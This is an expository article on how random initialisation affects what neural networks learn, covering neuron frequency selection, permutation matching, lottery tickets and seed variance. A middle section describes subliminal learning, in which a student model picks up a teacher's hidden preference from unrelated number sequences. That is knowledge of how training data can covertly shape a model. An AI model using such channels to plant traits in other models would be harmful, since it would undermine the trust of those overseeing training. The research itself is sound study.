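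Ordinary neurons can also fail to reach a single frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) considers a lone neuron that starts active for just one pair of numbers, with an outgoing weight that counts against the right answer. Gradient descent switches it off permanently, and its weights stay spread evenly over all the frequencies. From other starting weights, the neuron stays active but only memorises one sum. Such starts have a positive probability, but they must be very rare when p is large, because the neuron has to be inactive on all the other pairs. A neuron that squares its total has no inactive range, so this can't happen in He and colleagues' derivation.

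### The same set from different starts

Two wide networks with different seeds can learn the same features, even if each neuron's frequency depends on its random weights. With p = 23 there are 11 frequencies, and the 512 neurons in He and colleagues' network covered all of them.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, later proved that a neuron whose initial weights point in a uniformly random direction is equally likely to end with any of the available frequencies or their counterparts. This holds for modular addition and any similar task in which the order of the two inputs doesn't matter. With small initial weights, the neurons also develop independently. For 11 frequencies, the chance that the neurons cover every frequency is therefore 11% with 20 neurons, 91% with 50 and 99.9% with 100.

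In such a network, the random start determines which frequency each neuron gets, but it hardly affects which frequencies appear across the whole network. The number of neurons per frequency is also fairly stable. With 512 neurons, it averages about 47 and typically varies by six or seven.

The output is stable as well. A single neuron gives a distorted picture of the answer, with errors that depend on its frequency and phase. When every frequency is equally common and the phases are evenly spread, most of these errors cancel. He and colleagues show that the score for a candidate answer c is then, up to a constant,

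2 if c = a + b, plus 1 if c = 2a, plus 1 if c = 2b

with all sums taken modulo p. The right answer gets the highest score, whichever neurons carry which frequencies.

Two of these networks trained from different seeds learn the same features in different neurons. The seed therefore determines what each neuron learns, even though the data determine which features the network learns overall. As with the lucky neurons in the switch task, the particular random draw matters less to the network as a whole when there are more neurons.

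In Ding and colleagues' network, by contrast, the set of frequencies that survives training depends on the random start. If a network keeps four of 29 frequencies, there are 23,751 possible sets, and two networks that each kept a random four would share about 0.55 of a frequency on average. They attribute the small number of survivors to limited resources. More frequencies survived when the embedding had more dimensions, and fewer when weight decay was stronger. With no weight decay, every frequency survived, but the network failed to generalise.

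The number of neurons can't fully explain the difference. If each of the 100 neurons in the first hidden layer had learned one of the 29 frequencies at random, independently of the others, only about one frequency would have been missed. But these neurons all take the same embedding as input. If a frequency fades from the embedding, no neuron can use it, so the frequencies compete across the whole network and not just within each neuron. The set of features is therefore likely to be the same from any random start only if the network has enough neurons and they can develop separately.

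Adding neurons also doesn't guarantee that the network uses them. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 and measured how evenly the outgoing weights were spread over the neurons in the first hidden layer. If aⱼ is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights, the effective number of neurons is

(Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²

which is 100 if a hundred neurons have equal weights and the rest have none. With a standard optimiser, the effective number was about 154 out of 256. They then rescaled the gradients so that every neuron's incoming weights got a gradient of the same size, without changing its direction. From the same initial weights and with the same data, the number rose to 254. Both networks used the same method of adding with waves, and test accuracy was 99.8% and 97.6% respectively.

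The effective number varied little between seeds, so it depends on the training method and hardly at all on the random start. Under the standard method, making the layer eight times as wide raised it only from about 154 to 332. That would still be more than enough to cover the 15 frequencies available for p = 31, but in a task with thousands of possible features, a wide layer with many idle neurons might miss some of them.

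Language models could resemble either case, because nobody knows how many candidate features they have per neuron or how strongly those features compete. If common features attract many neurons and rare ones only a few, the common ones would probably recur across seeds, while the rare ones would depend on the random initialisation.

### How the start divides the work

Even when training always leads to the same features, the random start can determine how much each neuron contributes. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) proved this in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* for a very simple target, a weighted sum of the inputs. Two neurons are enough to compute such a target, as in the proofs about strong tickets. One points in the target's direction and computes its positive values, and the other points in the opposite direction and computes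 its negative values. With exactly two neurons, this is the only exact solution, apart from swapping or rescaling them.

With four or more neurons, there are infinitely many others. Suppose the target is just the left input. It can also be written as

left = ½(left + right) + ½(left − right)

and two neurons can compute each half. None of the four then points along the target, yet the network makes no errors. Gradient descent would never leave such a solution, since a network without errors has no gradient.

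Tsikouras and colleagues proved that SGD, starting from small weights, aligns every neuron closely with one of the target's two directions. While the network's output is near zero, its error nearly equals the target. For inputs drawn from a normal distribution, the average gradient then moves each neuron's incoming weights along the line of those two directions, whichever way the weights point. The part of the weights along that line grows, and the rest stays about as small as it started. The sign of a neuron's outgoing weight determines which of the two directions it takes.

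The exact solutions all compute the same function with zero error, so neither the data nor the error favours the aligned ones. Gradient descent tends to reach them because of the path it takes from small initial weights.

The initial weights then decide how the neurons divide the work. Let A be the size of a neuron's outgoing weight, and B the part of its incoming weights that points in the direction it will take. Early in training, each step changes them approximately as follows, where τ is a small step size:

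new A = A + (τ/2) · B

new B = B + (τ/2) · A

Each one feeds the other. Their average, G = (A + B)/2, which the paper calls the growing mode, rises by the same factor in every neuron, while the difference between them dies away. A neuron's final contribution is proportional to the product of its two layers' weights, and so to G². Its share among the neurons pointing the same way is therefore

share of neuron j = Gⱼ² / (sum of G² over those neurons)

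with G taken at initialisation.

Take two neurons that both end up pointing along the target. In suitable units, both have an outgoing weight of 1 and incoming weights of length 1. The first starts at 60 degrees to the target, so B is 0.5 and G is 0.75. The second starts at a right angle to it, so B is 0 and G is 0.5. Their shares are

0.75² / (0.75² + 0.5²) = 0.5625 / 0.8125 ≈ 69%

and about 31%. Both neurons learn the same feature, but the first contributes more than twice as much, because it started closer to the target's direction.

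Tsikouras and colleagues checked the formula in networks with 4, 16 and 64 neurons, using 20 inputs and 20 runs at each width. Every run reached the aligned solution. The correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and actual shares was at least 0.948, and the typical error in a share was at most about 9%. Once the neurons had aligned, their shares hardly changed while the network grew to fit the target.

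The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and no biases, a linear target, normally distributed inputs and a small, constant learning rate. At least a quarter of the outgoing weights must be positive and at least a quarter negative, and every neuron must start within 120 degrees of the direction it will take. Some of these conditions mattered little in experiments. All runs still aligned when every neuron started outside the 120-degree limit, and the formula also predicted the shares well for some curved targets that the network could only approximate.

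Small initial weights mattered. At five times the experiments' usual starting scale, every run still fitted the target. At 20 times, none did within the allotted 15,000 steps, and at 100 times some neurons were about 46 degrees out of alignment at the end. Xavier initialisation, a standard method, also failed to produce alignment in that time. Larger starting weights bring training closer to the lazy regime, where neurons barely change direction, so these results may not apply to networks that start from ordinary settings.

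## What a trained model keeps of its random start

One way researchers look for traces of the random start in larger networks is to average the weights of two trained networks. If both had learned the same features in the same neurons, the averaged network should work about as well as either one. When the two started from different random weights, the averaged network usually works far worse.

Neuron order is part of the reason, as the barrier between the two-pixel network A and its neuron-swapped copy showed. In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that for most pairs of networks trained with SGD, reordering one network's neurons removes the barrier between them. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) gives a formal version, in which reordering removes the barrier with high probability once the networks exceed some minimum width.

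### Matching neurons before averaging

Ainsworth and colleagues developed three ways to find a good order:

- Run both networks on the same inputs and pair their neurons so that the activations agree as closely as possible.
- Pair neurons with similar incoming and outgoing weights. The order of one layer affects the best order of the next, so the method improves one layer at a time until nothing changes. It takes seconds and needs no data.
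- Search for the order that gives the averaged network the lowest error. This works best but is by far the slowest.

All three matching methods removed the loss barrier between networks trained on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, matching by weights removed it for ResNet-20 networks only when Ainsworth and colleagues used much wider versions. On ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67%.

Averaging causes some of the remaining damage even when the neurons are well matched. If two matched neurons have equal variance and their activations have a correlation of 0.6, their average has 20% less variance than either neuron, and such losses can build up over many layers. *REPAIR* (2022) corrects this by rescaling the averaged network's neurons. For two aligned ResNet-50s on ImageNet, the correction cut the barrier from 76% to 20%.

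Reordering neurons can't help if the two networks use different features. Averaging network A, which compares the pixels, with network B, which counts them, gives −0.25 for the right-lit picture and 0.75 for the fully lit one, instead of 1 and 0. Swapping A's neurons first only moves the −0.25 to the left-lit picture. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a counterexample of this kind, in which no reordering removes the barrier between two good solutions. The conjecture concerns only solutions that SGD reaches, so the counterexample doesn't refute it.

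When a barrier remains after reordering, the search may have missed a better order, because there are far too many to check. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) found no order that removed the barrier between narrow fully connected networks, and suggests that these had learned solutions that differ by more than the order of their neurons. According to *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), the barrier between sufficiently wide networks nearly vanishes without any reordering, so a low barrier between them doesn't prove that their neurons correspond.

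Ainsworth and colleagues could not find an order of the neurons that aligned two networks well early in training. The 2022 paper on random initialisations instead found the order that aligned two networks after training, then applied it to their initial weights. The average of the two untrained networks then performed above chance. Neurons that ended up matching must therefore have been slightly alike from the start, much as a neuron's initial waves predict its final frequency in modular addition.

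*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) found that a single reordering of neurons can align two networks throughout training and iterative pruning. It also points out that the existing evidence concerns pairs of networks. A network may need one reordering to match a second network and a different one to match a third.

### Moving a lottery ticket to new random weights

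Winning tickets usually do worse when their surviving weights get new random values, which seemed to show that the original values were special. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (Adnan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do worse only because the mask was made for a different neuron order.

They trained two full networks from different random weights and pruned one of them to get a mask. They then matched the two networks' neurons by their activations, reordered the mask accordingly, and used it to train the second network from an early point in its own training. The table gives test accuracy with 90% of the weights removed.

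| Network | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 at four times the width, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 92.76% | 78.37% |
| Mask with its original weights | 91.15% | 75.35% |
| Reordered mask, new weights | 89.38% | 72.48% |
| Unchanged mask, new weights | 88.68% | 71.05% |

Reordering closed 28% of the gap between new and original weights on CIFAR-10 and 33% on CIFAR-100. In wider networks, where the neurons are easier to match, it closed most of the gap. On ImageNet it gained almost two points at high levels of pruning, but a large gap remained.

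Part of the original weights' apparent advantage therefore came only from the order of their neurons. Imperfect matching may explain some of the remaining gap, but Adnan and colleagues can't rule out that the original weights have a further advantage.

Finding the order requires a fully trained version of the second network, so the mask gains a small amount of information about that network's solution. An ordering of 512 neurons holds at most about 3,900 bits, while a mask that keeps 10% of the connections between two layers of that size can hold about 123,000 bits. Nearly all the information in the reordered mask therefore came from a network with a different random start.

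The new networks also did not relearn the old solution. Five tickets trained from the original weights disagreed with one another on 3.5% of CIFAR-10 test images on average, while five networks with reordered masks disagreed on 10.7%. Networks that Adnan and colleagues separately trained and pruned disagreed on 9.3%.

Rewinding was essential, as it is for ordinary tickets in networks of this size. Neither the original nor the reordered mask worked well from truly random weights, so the result is about weights that already had some training.

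### Learning a trait from unrelated data

A shared start can also affect what one model learns from another. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" through data that seem to have nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

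1. Instruct the teacher to love cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune the student on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often says "cat". Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with independent initialisations, which suggested that transfer requires a shared initialisation.

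They also demonstrated the effect in a small digit classifier, where the shared start is a set of random weights. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this experiment with 100 seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify MNIST digits using only the ten. The student starts from the teacher's initial random weights and learns to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of pure noise. Although it never trained on digits or their labels, the student classified 55% of test digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

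Cloud and colleagues' explanation uses the same linear approximation as the tangent kernel. Let Δ be a small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and g(x) the slopes of an output with respect to each weight at the shared start. On input x, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Δ · g(x). A gradient step of size η towards the teacher's output therefore changes the student's weights by

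η · (Δ · g(x)) · g(x)

Multiplying this by Δ shows how far the step goes in the teacher's direction:

η · (Δ · g(x))²

Because a square is never negative, no input can push the student away from the teacher's change. Suppose each model has two weights and only the teacher's first weight changed, by 0.1. An input with slopes 0.6 and 0.8 moves the student's weights by 0.036η and 0.048η. An input with slopes −0.6 and 0.8 moves them by 0.036η and −0.048η. The changes to the second weight cancel, and the changes to the first add up. If the teacher's change was a small step that reduced its error on digits, training the student to copy the teacher's outputs on noise reduces the student's error on digits too, or at least doesn't increase it.

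The argument fails if the student has different initial weights, because the two models' outputs then differ for reasons unrelated to Δ. It also covers only one small step. Kitkana and Arora found that, over a full training run, the copying gradient and the digit gradient were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, though the cosine was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed the part of each step that would have improved digit classification, the student copied the three outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%.

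### How much a shared start matters in language models

In the language-model experiments, teacher and student usually start from the same pretrained model, so they share everything it learned in pretraining as well as whatever remains of its random initial weights.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher behaves much like a random network when it produces numbers, so the link between its preference for cats and the numbers it favours is accidental and has nothing to do with meaning. On this account, a student can pick up the preference from the numbers only if its own weights contain the same link.

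Tang and colleagues tested how much the random start contributes by varying it separately from the pretraining data. They used Pythia models with 160 million weights and OLMo models with about a billion, none of them trained to chat. They measured how likely each student trained on a biased teacher's numbers was to name the teacher's favourite animal, and compared these students with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers.

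The table shows the share of students that scored above every control and, for those students, the median rise in probability over a matched control. "Data" means the order of the text for Pythia and the collection of text for OLMo.

| Shared by teacher and student | Pythia: above all controls | Pythia: median rise | OLMo: above all controls | OLMo: median rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
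| Initial weights, not data | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Data, not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

Some transfer occurred in every condition, so transfer does not require a shared random start. In Pythia, sharing the initial weights helped much more than sharing the data order. In OLMo, sharing the initial weights made no clear difference, and sharing the text helped a little. In both families, sharing the whole pretrained model helped far more than either.

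Tang and colleagues also retrained Pythia-160M on different hardware, with the same initial weights and data order. Transfer between the retrained model and the original was only about as strong as between models that shared initial weights but not data order, so rounding differences may matter about as much here as a new data order.

A shared start was also not enough for strong transfer. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with models saved at different points in pretraining, starting each teacher and its student from the same saved model. Transfer was weak at the earlier points and rose sharply later, although even the early teachers had learned their preference almost perfectly. If what remained of the random weights were enough, transfer should have been strong in the early models, since they had moved less from those weights.

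Some of the signal also lies in how often the teacher uses each number, which is simpler than an accidental link that works only between matching models. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn independently at the teacher's frequencies, Pythia students kept 40% to 92% of the transfer, but OLMo students kept only 5% to 36%. In earlier experiments with chat models, however, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

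When students were instead trained to copy the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, those that shared the teacher's model had no consistent advantage. However, these probabilities include the ones for animal names, so they give the student more direct information about the trait than numbers do.

Nief and colleagues found that the number effect is fragile. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The effect weakened or vanished when the addition was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a Qwen model named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the fine-tuning, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. Without fine-tuning, the rate was 8.9%.

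Tang and colleagues disagree that transfer requires LoRA. They got it while training all the weights, but only with plain SGD and a suitable learning rate, and the successful students became worse at predicting ordinary text.

### Differences in behaviour between seeds

A model's seed usually makes little difference to its scores on standard tests. Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten training runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was similar across seeds of the same size. The only two outliers were runs at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in their training error.

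Models with similar accuracy can give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between models trained from different seeds using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models had only begun to give non-random answers, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. With four equally popular answers per question, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time.

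Small differences in accuracy between seeds can also come from the particular questions in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an older language model, 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. For the smaller model, the error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs. The paper estimates that this would have been 0.21 points with unlimited similar questions. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation reflected real differences in accuracy between runs.

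Training runs can differ much more on questions unlike the training data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test pairs, but accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs that swapped subject and object. Some runs almost always accepted that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor".

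All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the random weights of a new output layer and the randomness of the training batches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) explains that on a related test, the successful runs used sentence structure while the others relied mostly on which words appeared. It also cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the two groups lie in separate low-error regions of weight space. Both strategies fit the training data, and the randomness of fine-tuning was enough to determine which one a run learned.

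Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found similar splits in models trained from scratch. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups: those that handled the longer numbers well and those that mostly failed. Larger models were more likely to succeed, but size did not determine the outcome of any one run.

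In another test, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both of two possible rules. For "The unicorn that can fly does move", the correct rule moves the main verb's "does" to the front, while a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, "can". Most six-layer models applied the correct rule every time, but some never did, although all had the same mix of training sentences.

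Zhao and colleagues lacked the resources to train many large models from scratch, so they replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of pretrained Qwen models with random weights and continued training. They used 80 seeds for each mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When 10% of the data were multiple-choice questions, some of the 0.5-billion-weight models scored 25% or more on such questions, while the rest scored near 0% because they had not learned the answer format. When the share was at least 20%, every seed learned the format. The 1.5-billion-weight models all learned it at 10%. The random start mattered most when a model had barely enough capacity or data to learn the skill.

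These studies change the initial weights and the training order together, so they don't show which one causes the differences. Zhao and colleagues cite a crossed experiment by Dodge and colleagues as finding that the two contribute equally, but it covered only fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison for whole networks, using Pythia models, and found that the initial weights mattered more than data order. However, they measured how well a preference passes between models, and nobody has run a comparable test of which skills a language model learns.
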